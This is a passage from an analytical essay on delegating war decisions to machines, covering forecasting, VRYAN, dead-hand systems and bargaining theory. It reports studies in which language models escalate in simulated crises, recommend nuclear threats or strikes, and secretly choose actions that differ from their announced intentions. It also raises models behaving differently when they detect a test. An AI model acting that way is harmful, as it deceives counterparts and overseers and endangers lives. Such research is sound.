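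Western help was harder to predict because it depended on decisions that other governments had not yet made, and partly on the forecasts themselves. Cohen and O'Brien argue that pessimism about Ukraine limited the military support it received before the invasion, since some analysts thought the war would end too soon for aid to matter. If every Western government had believed a machine that predicted a quick Russian victory, Ukraine might have received less help and the prediction might have come true. Dubarle raised a similar worry in 1948, when he wrote that people's reactions make predictions unstable.

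More data could reduce the uncertainty about morale or foreign aid, but not the uncertainty caused by luck. A forecaster can allow for luck by giving a probability, but if luck plays a large part in a certain kind of war, even a perfect forecaster will have to give many probabilities close to 50 per cent. That would disappoint a government hoping for a clear verdict, and the system's designers might be tempted to make its forecasts look more certain than they should.

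### Beating the human forecasters

A supporter of the machine can accept all of this and reply that people made the 2022 forecasts, and the machine only has to forecast better than they did. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024), a response to Cohen and O'Brien, says that wars are inherently hard to predict, from how they start to how they end. That difficulty applies to generals as much as to computers.

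This is a strong reply, and the 2026 tournaments strengthen it, but they do not settle the matter. The human participants were not intelligence analysts with access to secret reports, and few questions were about how a war would end if a particular government started it. The right test would give the machine and a government's own analysts the same questions on the same day and keep both sets of answers sealed. The questions would have to cover political results as well as battles, so someone would first have to define success.

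Such a test could take centuries. Suppose the analysts' average squared error is 0.22 and the machine's is 0.20, and that the difference typically varies by 0.15 from one war to the next. It would take more than 200 wars to be reasonably sure the machine was better. Lindley and Schildkraut's list has about one large war every two years after 1945, and at that rate the test would last over 400 years. If the machine were much better, with an error of 0.12, about nine wars might be enough, which would still take nearly two decades.

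Organisers could get results sooner by asking smaller questions, such as whether a city will fall within a month, whether an ally will send troops or whether a ceasefire will last until spring. They could ask hundreds of these about one war, but the answers would not be independent. An analyst who had overrated the Russian army in February 2022 would have been wrong about many cities for the same reason, so a hundred questions about one war provide much less evidence than one question about each of a hundred wars.

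The test should also include analysts who can consult the machine, as they would with an advisory system. If these analysts forecast better than the machine alone, its success against unaided people would be a reason to use it as an adviser but not to let it decide.

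## Would the machine be impartial?

A machine could forecast wars better than any team of analysts and still be biased towards fighting or towards peace. Supporters of delegation expect it to be impartial, but this can mean four different things: that the machine has no emotions, has no personal interest in the result, treats similar cases alike, or is neutral between its own state and others. A system can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

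The claims about emotion and personal interest seem the safest, but they may not hold for language models. Feng Shuai called an AI policymaker immune to passion, honour and fear because software doesn't get angry or run for election. Language models, however, learn from text that people wrote, including a great deal about honour and ambition. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. One of them, Claude, wrote that looking unable to defend its borders "would end my personal legacy and the state's global dominance".

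Claude had no legacy to lose, but it was playing a leader and wrote what a leader might write. It is unclear from the text whether this reason affected its choice. Still, even with nothing at stake, a machine trained on human speeches and memoirs may act as if it cared about standing, which motivated many of the wars in Lebow's data.

A program that applies fixed rules is automatically consistent, but a language model can answer the same question differently on a second try.

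A government that builds a machine to decide on its wars wants it to serve its own country, not to be neutral between states. Feng told the South China Morning Post that a state without AI would be at "an absolute disadvantage" against a rival that had it. He was describing AI that helps one side compete, and a neutral machine would be no use for that. It would sometimes recommend giving up a province to a neighbour with the better claim, and few governments would pay for such a machine.

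A machine that serves one state could at least be neutral about facts. It could estimate the enemy's strength without exaggerating it, then use that estimate to find the best course for its own state. Most supporters probably have this kind of neutrality in mind, but it doesn't settle what counts as best.

### How the objective changes the verdict

Suppose a government gives victory 100 points and defeat none, and its machine estimates a 70 per cent chance of victory. War would bring 70 points on average. The government subtracts 40 for the losses from fighting, which leaves 30. Peace is worth 20, so the machine chooses war.

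A second government uses the same machine, data and forecast, but also subtracts 20 points for the foreign civilians who would die. This lowers the score for war to 10, so the machine chooses peace.

Neither verdict contains an error, and each machine would give the same answer every time. The forecast still matters, since the first government would fight whenever its chance of winning was above 60 per cent, and the second only when it was above 80 per cent. Between those two figures, the decision depends entirely on whether harm to foreign civilians counts.

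A machine that was neutral between the two sides would weigh their gains and losses equally. Suppose each side values victory at 100 points, defeat at zero and peace at 20, and loses 40 points by fighting. One side has to win, so a war would give the two countries 100 points between them and take away 80, leaving 20. Peace would give them 40. The neutral machine would therefore choose peace however likely its own state was to win. It would recommend a war only for some larger gain, such as stopping a massacre.

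Governments may find it hard to supply these numbers. The researchers who spoke to the South China Morning Post said their systems need a clear set of goals, which is sometimes missing at the start of a diplomatic exchange. Ministers who disagree about what they want often agree on a vague phrase instead. A machine cannot work with one, so if the ministers did not resolve their disagreement, a programmer would have to decide for them.

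### The KGB's computer model

In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, developed a computer model that analysed national data for signs of war. It put the model into use in 1979 and called it VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The wider effort to detect such an attack is usually known as RYaN. These details come from declassified American intelligence, so they are second-hand and incomplete.

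VRYAN held 40,000 pieces of data, each with its own weight. About 200 KGB employees kept it up to date, with help from economists and military experts, and the state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. Its designers reportedly chose the military, political and economic factors they thought had decided the Second World War.

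The model combined all this into a single score for Soviet power, with the United States fixed at 100. The experts who ran it thought their country would be safe from an American first strike at 60, though they would have preferred 70. They regarded 40 as the critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military leadership would tell the politicians that they could not guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

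According to one account, the Soviet Union would have attacked first within a few weeks of dropping below 40. But the model apparently was not linked to any military plan, and there is no evidence that the Politburo, the country's ruling committee, ever drew up plans based on its results.

The number may have been about right, since the Soviet economy was falling behind. The fear came from how KGB analysts interpreted it. They assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority, so they treated a measure of Soviet weakness as a measure of danger. If American power had grown by an eighth while Soviet power stood still, the score would have dropped from 45 to 40, even if nobody in Washington had thought of attacking. Analysts who believed that a stronger America would feel safer could have concluded from the same drop that war was becoming less likely.

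Fear may have affected the data too. Warsaw Pact sources credited the Pershing II, an American missile that NATO began to deploy in Europe in late 1983, with a range of 2,500 kilometres. Its real range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites in West Germany. We don't know whether the higher figure went into VRYAN, but when the people supplying a model's data are afraid, their fear can bias its results.

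The Politburo reportedly received VRYAN's results every month. Most of its members had trained as engineers and may have found a calculated score more impressive than an intelligence officer's opinion. In 1988 American analysts thought the results might have added to the KGB's sense of urgency about a surprise attack. If so, the KGB's own fear had shaped the results that it then took as confirmation.

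VRYAN was a crude program by today's standards, and it is unclear how much it influenced Soviet leaders. But it had no emotions and no career to protect, and as far as anyone knows it applied its weights consistently. Three of the four claims about impartiality could be true of it, and its output could still mislead the people who relied on it.

### Language models in simulated crises

The KGB at least knew what it had assumed about the United States, but the makers of a language model may not know which assumptions it picked up from its training text. Researchers look for these assumptions by giving models invented crises and recording which actions the models choose.

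*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which eight simulated countries interacted for 14 days. The researchers tested five language models, using one at a time to run all eight countries. Each day, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. Another model then summarised the consequences. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyber attack, and others began with no conflict.

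All five models escalated in some form, and most did so even in the scenario that began peacefully. They tended to get into arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The models dated from 2023 and included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Rivera and colleagues warn that the wording of the models' instructions probably affected the results.

Max Lamparth, a researcher on that project, also worked on a 2024 study that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and took little account of differences between opponents. Those differences matter in a decision on war because a frightened enemy calls for a different response from a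 greedy one.

The Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI later ran larger tests. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention abroad, cooperation and alliances, swapping the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

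In August 2026, the same group published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a test on nuclear policy with 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, each model advised a nuclear-armed state and picked one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. Eight models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

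Recommendations of a nuclear attack made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers on escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and attacks together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Both models are Chinese, so the developer's nationality does not explain this gap.

The state receiving the advice made a bigger difference. Averaged over all the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 per cent when the state was North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States, the lowest of the nine states. In the earlier test, by contrast, the United States got more aggressive advice than Russia or China. The two tests used different models and asked about different actions, so their results do not strictly contradict each other. But a government that had adjusted its system in 2025 to offset a tilt towards American escalation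 might have needed to undo the adjustment a year later.

Different advice for different countries is not necessarily unfair. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, while China has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. A sensible adviser would take both policies into account. Jensen and colleagues read a sample of the models' explanations and found that a quarter of those written for China mentioned its no-first-use promise. They decline to call the differences bias, because that would require a neutral standard to measure them against.

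### The same question asked again

Consistency is easier to judge, because it can be checked without knowing the right answer. In Jensen and colleagues' test, all five of a model's answers matched on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Gemini was the most consistent, at 72 per cent, and DeepSeek the least, at 25. For comparison, a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time on every question would give the same answer five times running on about 44 per cent of them.

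Many of the disagreements between runs were small, such as a conventional threat in one and a conventional attack in another. But on 24 per cent of the escalation questions, a model gave a nuclear answer in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

A government could reduce this problem by asking the machine many times and taking the majority answer. If 60 per cent of its answers favour war, the majority of 101 answers will favour war about 98 times out of 100. The verdict would then be repeatable, but the government would be going to war on a nearly even split. Consistency also does not imply restraint. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it chose nuclear attack more often than any other.

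Asking a model the same question many times does not help when its answer depends on something that should be irrelevant, such as the language of the question. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same scenario in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. Each model advised a country with nuclear weapons in a conflict with a country that had none. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory and carried no risk of retaliation. In one version, the country was certain to win without a launch, so the strike achieved nothing. These are the percentages of runs in which four of the models launched anyway.

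| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 93 |

GPT-5.2 was quite consistent and launched nearly every time, while Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro were inconsistent. A French adviser and a Japanese adviser could have given Gemini the same facts and received opposite recommendations.

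The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet, in English, to write its analysis in Japanese, it launched in 37 per cent of runs. When he told it to write in English, it launched in 93 per cent, more than double the rate without any such instruction. An instruction that looks like a formatting note can therefore change whether the model launches. Touchent suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons focuses more on the victims, but he could not inspect the training data to check.

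Payne's crisis games show that time pressure can change a model's choices. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against itself. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In the games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. In every game with a deadline, it used at least tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, and it won six of its eight games against them. Someone who had tested it only without a deadline would have thought it almost too restrained.

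The effect of deadlines is less clearly a fault than the effect of language, because a deadline is a real feature of a crisis and people also take more risks when they are about to lose for good. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines used different scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may account for part of the change.

### What role-played crises can show

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of Payne's games, and no model ever chose any of the eight concession options. This doesn't mean that a government using these models would face nuclear war in nearly every crisis, because the states were fictional, the games had winners and losers, and the instructions gave some leaders reckless personalities. The rules also included accidents, and two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened when the program randomly replaced GPT-5.2's choice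 with a more extreme one.

Touchent's scenario was even further from a real decision. He told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians. He presented the scenario as a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. If a model launches in a game but refuses outside it, the launch is evidence of how it plays games, and perhaps weaker evidence of how it would act in a war. The model might also be more careful when it detects a test than in actual use, so the game could overstate or understate its willingness to launch.

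Fixed lists of options also cause problems, because they can exclude useful answers. Jensen and colleagues repeated some of their questions with "none of the above" added. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. That may be the most useful answer, and the original yes-or-no questions didn't allow it. On escalation, the models chose "none of the above" less often, in 12 of 64 answers.

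Comparisons within an experiment are much more trustworthy than the overall rates. If two runs differ only in language, the artificial story cannot explain a difference in their results, because both runs share it. The story also cannot explain why a model gives different answers to the same question. The experiments are therefore good evidence that these models are inconsistent, but weaker evidence that they are warlike, because the overall rates depend heavily on how the researchers set up the games.

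It is also unclear whether people would do better. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to compare with the machines', and a group of experts might well agree on fewer than 43 per cent of the questions. Lamparth's study did include experts and found them less aggressive than the models, but it tested older models in a single crisis. A real government system would have its own instructions, documents and software, any of which could change its advice, so officials would have to test that particular system.

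### Who sets the weights

An operator who can change a system's parameters can change its verdict, as the Chinese researchers admitted about their own system. In the example with the two governments, reducing the deduction for foreign civilians from 20 to 5 would raise the value of war to 25, more than that of peace. A minister who saw only the verdict would have no reason to suspect tampering. Requiring two people from different departments to approve every change, and logging each one, would make this harder.

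Most governments cannot build a leading language model and would have to buy or license one from a commercial supplier. The supplier would already have chosen the training text, decided which answers to reward and set rules about what the model refuses to discuss. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's caution came from training in which people rated its answers and tended to mark down aggressive ones, though he cannot prove this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the preferences of raters who were presumably thinking about chatbots had a large effect on how a simulated state behaved in a nuclear crisis.

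Suppliers can also change their rules on military use. Erskine and Miller recount that OpenAI dropped its ban on military and warfare uses in January 2024 but kept its ban on weapons development. In February 2025 Google removed a promise not to design AI for weapons. Meta kept a ban on military use in its published rules but let defence partners work under looser ones. All these changes made the models more available to armed forces. A company could equally tighten its rules, and a state that relied on its model to decide on war might find during a crisis that the model no longer answered certain questions.

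Erskine and Miller think such dependence challenges the state's monopoly on the legitimate use of force. They also point out that technology companies benefit from talk of a race with China, which helps them argue against regulation, for example over the use of copyrighted text. This gives suppliers a motive to encourage fear of a rival, but it is not evidence that any company has built that fear into a model. The four Chinese models in Jensen and colleagues' test behaved differently from one another, which suggests that a supplier's country is a poor guide to its product's behaviour.

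A state could partly protect itself by keeping its own copy of a model and testing updates before accepting them. This is easier with models whose makers publish the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. But the state could have the weights without understanding them, and it would still depend on choices the supplier made in training.

### Measuring and correcting a machine's bias

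Defenders of the machine can reply that its biases are at least easy to find. Testers can ask it the same question many times, in random order, replacing France with Pakistan to see whether the answers change. A president could not be expected to keep answering honestly under such repetition. About 700 independent answers from each of two versions of a system are enough to detect reliably whether a change has raised its rate of nuclear threats from 10 to 15 per cent. This kind of test can be run without waiting for any wars, whereas testing whether the machine forecasts wars accurately could take centuries.

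A machine's biases are easier to measure than a leader's, which is a real advantage. In experiments with language models, researchers found the effect of Japanese within a few thousand runs. Psychologists took decades to build a comparable picture of human hawkishness, and they still cannot say how much it affected any particular leader.

The claim that a machine's bias is also easier to correct has much less support. Engineers can retrain a model or rewrite its instructions, while students who had learned about a bias went on showing it. But a correction may not carry over to other situations. Claude was among the least forceful models on Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Training a model to avoid nuclear threats might not make it cooperate more on treaties.

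Engineers also need to know what they are correcting a model towards. In their 2025 benchmark, Jensen and colleagues recommend adjusting models to fit an institution's objectives. For a defence ministry, that would mean making the model more loyal, which is sensible if the ministry wants a useful adviser but would make the model less neutral. Scale AI, which helped to write both benchmarks, also sells AI for military planning, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion that ready-made models need adjusting. The tests shouldn't be ignored because of this, but it is a reason for others to repeat them.

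Some biases would pass every test of this kind. If the KGB had run VRYAN a thousand times on the same data, it would presumably have got the same score each time. The mistake was the belief that a superior America would be tempted to attack, and only someone who doubted it would have thought to test it. It would have been trivial to correct the program by changing what a score of 40 meant, but an officer would first have had to persuade the KGB that it was wrong about its main enemy.

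## How would other states respond?

If American officials had known what a score of 40 meant to the KGB, they could have tried to keep the Soviet score above it. Other governments would likewise closely watch a machine that decided on war, and change their behaviour in response. The hopeful view is that some of these changes would prevent wars, because governments with reliable estimates of how a war would end could agree on that outcome without fighting.

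### The deal that both sides miss

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when both sides lose lives and money. Whatever the result, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand, so something must have kept them from finding such an agreement.

In an invented example of his reasoning, states A and B dispute a prize worth 100, such as land they could divide. A would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and fighting would leave each side 10 worse off. On average, war is worth 50 to A (60 minus 10) and 30 to B (40 minus 10). Both therefore do better than war under any deal that gives A more than 50 and B more than 30, which means any deal where A gets between 50 and 70.

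The range of acceptable settlements disappears if both sides are too optimistic. If A puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent, it will demand at least 70. If B thinks A's chance is only 50 per cent, it will concede at most 60. If both governments trusted a forecast that put A's chance at 60 per cent, the range would again run from 50 to 70.

Correcting only one side's estimate might be enough to allow a settlement. If A believed its machine's estimate that it had a 60 per cent chance of winning, it would accept any settlement that gave it more than 50 per cent, while B, still believing the chances were even, would concede up to 60. This is a good argument for the machine, because an overconfident government could benefit from it even if no rival trusted it.

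But accuracy on one side can also cause a war. Suppose state A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war against state B, but its cautious leaders think the chance is 60 per cent. They would settle for between 50 and 60 per cent of what is in dispute. If a machine corrected their estimate, they would hold out for 70 per cent, and B, which had seen none of the evidence, would refuse.

In 1904, Japan and Russia disagreed about how a war between them would go. Japan's leaders had clear intelligence about Russian weaknesses in the region, and their chief of staff put the chance of victory at 50 per cent if Japan attacked at once. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, and had made no real concessions in the talks of 1903. A machine that relied on the two countries' capability scores would probably also have predicted a Russian victory.

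### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon explains why Japan did not try to show the Russians its evidence, and his explanation is the main difficulty for the hopeful view. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army. A detailed account of how Japan meant to win might have convinced them, but it would also have spoiled the plan. States generally hide strengths they hope to use by surprise, and they exaggerate their power in order to get better terms.

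A trusted estimate would need data that governments have good reasons to withhold or falsify. An international body could run one machine on both states' secret figures and publish only the result, but each state would still have a motive to cheat. If B faked enough strength to lower A's reported chance of winning from 60 to 50 per cent, the deals acceptable to both would give A 40–60 per cent of the prize instead of 50–70, and B could expect to keep about 10 percentage points more. Inspectors might catch some of this, but a state that lets inspectors count its missiles also shows them where the missiles are.

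It is even harder to find out how much a rival is willing to suffer. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. German leaders largely disregarded the warning, because they knew Russia had a reason to give it whether or not it meant to fight. In Fearon's model, the other side learns nothing from statements a government can make without expense or risk. A government has to do something expensive or risky to show that it is serious, such as mobilising troops, and that can itself make war more likely.

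Two governments can accept the same military forecast and still end up at war. Suppose A and B are disputing something worth 100, and both put A's chance of winning a war at 60 per cent, but A doesn't know how much harm B expects from fighting. There is a 60 per cent chance that B puts the harm at 30 and would concede up to 90, and a 40 per cent chance that B puts it at only 10 and would concede no more than 70. If A demands 70, it gets 70. If it demands 90, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting 90 and otherwise fights a war worth 50 to it, for an average of 74. A machine built to maximise A's average gain would demand 90 and accept a 40 per cent risk of war, while a nervous president might settle for 70.

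*War Is in the Error Term* takes Fearon's argument further and compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, a machine might identify the conditions that make war possible but still be unable to predict which crises would end in war.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

In Fearon's other main explanation, two governments that have no secrets from each other and agree on every number may still fight because neither can trust the other to keep a deal once the balance of power has changed.

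Suppose A and B share a prize worth 100 in each of two decades, and the winner of a war now would keep the whole prize in both. A has a 30 per cent chance of winning now, but will have an 80 per cent chance in ten years. War again costs each side 10. If B attacks now, it can expect 130 (70 per cent of 200, minus 10). If it waits, A will be strong enough in the second decade to leave B with only 10. Even if A gives up the entire prize in the first decade, B will end up with 110, so B does better by attacking now.

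Both would gain from a lasting deal that gave B 70 and A 30 in each decade. Over the two decades, B would get 140, and A would get 60 instead of the 50 it could expect from war. But A cannot bind itself to such a deal, and in the second decade it will be able to demand 90. B fears the peace it will have to accept then more than it fears an attack.

Preventive wars may be common. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as one. Better forecasts could make the problem worse by showing a declining state how far it would fall, and when. The KGB officers who watched their score drop towards 40 had a crude forecast of this kind.

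Full delegation might solve this problem. A could build a machine that would claim only 30 in each decade, and give up the power to overrule it. This would reassure B only if B inspected the program and believed that A could never replace it. That would be hard to believe, because A's government would gain 60 in the second decade by switching the machine off.

### Playing against a known rule

A rival that knows how much a state will tolerate before it fights can take exactly that much. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, where neither side has secrets, one state does this and no war follows.

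A neighbour could easily exploit a machine with a fixed threshold by keeping each loss just below it. If the machine went to war over any single loss above 10, the neighbour could take 9 this year and 9 the next. Its designers could make it add up losses over time, but a neighbour who knew the limit on the total would stop just short of it. People also have limits, but these are harder for a rival to work out, and a president may not know his own limit until he reaches it. Consistency is part of what makes a machine look impartial, but it would also help a rival predict when the machine would go to war.

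Keeping the rule secret would make it harder to exploit but also weaken deterrence, since a rival cannot respect a limit it doesn't know about. The rule might not stay secret, either. If a government built its system on a commercial language model, a rival could buy access to the same model and test it on thousands of invented crises, much as researchers have done.

Rivals could also feed the machine false information. In *Whither Skynet?*, an article on nuclear command systems, O'Brien (2019) points out that an adversary has a strong incentive to flood sensors with misleading data before a crisis. Computers have mastered the board game Go, in which both players can see every piece. In a real conflict, though, the enemy may attack the satellites and communications networks that carry the data, and a machine would have to decide using whatever still arrived. O'Brien admits that people would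 struggle with this too.

Forgeries are another danger. Deeks and colleagues expect states and armed groups to use machine learning to produce fake videos of commanders ordering an attack, or fake threats of war from politicians. The forger could be a third party to the dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, warn that hackers might try to start a nuclear war between two of their enemies by breaking into an automated launch system.

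Software can also help uncover what a rival is hiding. In 1962 American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and others of it unloading in Cuba shortly before the missile crisis. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing what the ship had probably delivered. O'Brien would like software to make such connections for analysts almost instantly and leave the decision to people.

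### A machine that strikes back

The usual argument for letting a machine do more than analysis is the speed of modern missiles. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued that the United States might need an automated nuclear response because its leaders were running out of time to decide. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes, and one launched from a submarine takes about 15. An engineer they quote thinks a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might leave only six minutes. Under their proposal, the president would choose responses in advance, and artificial intelligence would detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces to carry it out.

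This would be automated self-defence, with a person's choices programmed in beforehand. But it could also start a war, because an American reply to a false alarm would be the first strike.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives to AI. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike and retaliate, although many Americans would already have died. It could attack first whenever intelligence showed that an enemy was about to. Or it could place fast missiles near its rivals and hope that the shared danger would lead them to negotiate. They found drawbacks in all three, and in AI, which they called "no panacea". They mainly wanted someone to deal with the shrinking decision time.

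Five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks, was more definite. After an election, the new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would remind the president of the relevant choice during an attack. In a crisis, the president could switch the system to automatic and tell the enemy so. Several differently designed algorithms would have to agree before a warning went further, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

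How much protection several algorithms give depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If three algorithms each misread 1 per cent of harmless events independently, all three will misread one harmless event in a million. But if one harmless event in a thousand is unusual enough that all three misread it, the rate is at least a thousand times higher. Lowther and McGiffin suggest training the algorithms on data from the present warning system, which has never recorded a real nuclear attack on the United States.

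In his reply to Lowther and McGiffin's first article, O'Brien doubts that warning times are shrinking as they say. The Avangard, a new Russian weapon that glides towards its target, is slower than an ordinary missile over long distances, so it would give the president more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast could arrive with little warning, but this has been true for decades. That leaves the six-minute hypersonic missile, which Lowther and McGiffin themselves described in 2019 as still under development.

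His alternatives are also simpler. American submarines with nuclear missiles are always at sea, and could carry a letter telling their commanders what to do if the government no longer existed. The president's aircraft could regain the ability to refuel in the air, which would keep him safe for longer while he decided. These measures answer most of the argument for automation, because a machine isn't needed to send a reply within minutes if the reply can wait for hours.

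### The Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union built a system of this kind, called Perimeter, but accounts differ on whether a person had to approve the launch. According to Lowther and McGiffin's second article, Perimeter, once activated, stays in constant contact with the leadership and treats a loss of contact as a sign that an American strike has killed them. It then launches missiles that transmit authorisation codes to the nuclear forces, which fire at the United States. Schwartz and Horowitz describe a system that monitors Soviet territory for a nuclear attack and, if it cannot reach the leaders, passes launch authority to a lower-level official.

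In the first account, the machine makes the final decision, while in the second it only determines who will. Public sources do not establish which account is correct. Viktor Yesin, who commanded Russia's missile forces in the 1990s, has said that Perimeter still works and has been improved. According to some media reports, it now uses AI, but an outsider would find that very hard to check.

Perimeter may have made a hasty war less likely. A leader who expects a surprise attack to destroy his ability to retaliate has a reason to launch at the first warning. If he knows that retaliation will follow even if he is killed, he can wait to see whether the warning is real. The American system that Lowther and McGiffin proposed in 2019 would give up some of this advantage, because it would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons.

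Schwartz and Horowitz recall several Cold War incidents in which early-warning systems falsely reported a nuclear attack and a person noticed the mistake. The Pacific Research Institute opinion article *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* claims that machines would have killed most of humanity if they had been in charge during a false alarm on 26 September 1983.

Other states' responses would depend on how the automated systems worked. A system that fired on a satellite's report alone would be much more dangerous than one that also waited for radar to confirm the launch, as American warning procedures do. One incident can prove that a warning system may fail and that a person may catch the failure, but not how often people would catch one. The historical record may also make people look more reliable than they are, because if someone had believed a false alarm and launched,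 few people might have survived to record it.

### Automated threats

Automating retaliation is defensive, but an aggressor could also automate a threat to keep other states from helping its victim. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would respond to an enemy's actions by itself. As an article in War on the Rocks explains, the more automatic the response, the less reason an enemy has to test whether the other side will carry out its threat.

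Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automating a nuclear launch changes how people respond to a threat, surveying more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Some respondents read that people would control the launch, and others read that an automated system would fire if it detected an intervention. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat, and it made members of parliament nine points more likely to support backing down.

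The result for the public is fairly solid, but the result for members of parliament is much weaker, because with about 50 people in each group, a nine-point difference could easily be chance. The members also did not find the automated threat more believable on average. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may instead have felt less sure what would happen, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer.

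Respondents knew that the automated system existed because the researchers told them. A real government would have only Russia's word for it, and a state that benefits when others believe in such a system has a reason to lie. The state could hardly publish the program as proof, since an enemy would search it for weaknesses. This is again the problem Fearon described, that a bluffing state can easily make the same claim as an honest one. Schwartz and Horowitz think a public announcement might still be somewhat credible, because leaders would damage their reputation if others caught them bluffing. A government that only partly believed the claim might still hesitate.

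An automated threat works only if the other side still has a choice. For example, Russia might set a system to fire if NATO troops enter Estonia, while NATO sets one to send them in if Russia invades. Russia might never invade if each government believed the other's system would act. But if either doubted it, or one system mistakenly classified an exercise as an invasion, both systems would carry out their threats and neither leader could back down.

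### When two machines meet

Machines could also start fighting when neither government had made a threat. *Artificial Intelligence and the Resort to Force* (Deeks, 2018) quotes a scenario from a New York Times blog in which Estonian and Russian soldiers patrol their border, each group with an armed robot. An Estonian soldier trips and his rifle goes off. The Russian robot interprets the shots as an attack, and in less than a second both robots are firing at people. A dozen soldiers are dead or injured before anyone can intervene.

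At this point the two governments could still agree that the shooting was an accident. That would be harder if other automated systems had already responded to it, or if nobody had seen how it began. Under water there might be no witnesses. An unmanned vessel could fire a warning shot at another state's vessel, and if that vessel's software had no category for warning shots, it could classify the shot as an attack.

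Small misreadings can compound quickly. Suppose each machine overestimates the force the other has used by 10 per cent, and responds with 20 per cent more than its estimate. Each response is then 32 per cent stronger than the last, and after ten responses the force is about 16 times that of the first attack. In a cyber conflict this might take seconds. If each machine instead responded with 20 per cent less than its estimate, the exchange would die down despite the same misreading. But a rival that discovered this rule could strike hard and accept the weaker response.

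The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law compares this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars off American share prices within minutes. It warns that a human in the loop may only delay escalation unless there is some way to stop the machines on every side. The comparison is useful but makes the military problem look easier than it is. No authority can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, and soldiers' deaths are permanent, whereas most of the value lost in a crash can return the same day.

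Fast weapons could also make a deal impossible before anyone fired. In the earlier example, two states dispute a prize of 100, and war has a cost of 10 for each. Suppose that A would win 75 per cent of the time if it attacked first but only 45 per cent if B did. A would then accept no less than 65 to hold back, and B no less than 45. Together they need 110, which is more than the prize. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often this large, and thinks it usually just leaves less room for agreement. Machines that found and hit targets faster could increase that advantage, though they might equally help the defender.

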